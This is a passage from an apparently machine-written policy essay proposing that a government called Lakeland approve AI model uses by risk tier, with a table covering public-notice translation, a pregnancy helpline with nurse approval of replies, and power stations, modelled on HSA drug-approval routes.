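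This comparison leaves out that a woman who gets no answer may go to a clinic, while one who gets false reassurance may stay at home. Even so, Lakeland should have looked at how well the helpline works now before choosing its limits. It should also check that approving the model's drafts takes nurses much less time than writing replies. If approval doesn't save much time, the middle row of the table is almost the same as a ban.

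Regulators reduce the problem by varying the rule with the stakes. HSA's *Verification or verification-CECA evaluation route for generic drug application* requires approval from only one reference agency for a generic drug, a copy of a medicine that doctors already know well. HSA also offers priority review for drugs that treat life-threatening conditions when patients have no good alternative. Lakeland could do something similar:

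| Use | Evidence needed | If the institutes are silent |
|---|---|---|
| translating public notices | one published report | go ahead, with spot checks |
| the pregnancy helpline | two sources with different interests, and a local test | a nurse approves every reply |
| running power stations | the same, plus full reports and a version that can't change | don't use the model |

Under these rules, the translation tool could be in use within days. The power station would have to wait, perhaps for years, but its engineers already have working software.

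Approval should also name the use it covers. When a company registers a new strength of a medicine through HSA's short review, the strength must be for the same condition and the same patients as before. Similarly, a ministry approved to use a tool for translating public notices shouldn't start translating medical records with it unless the specialists agree. The specialists should also decide which row of the table a new project belongs in, because a ministry in a hurry is likely to understate the risk.
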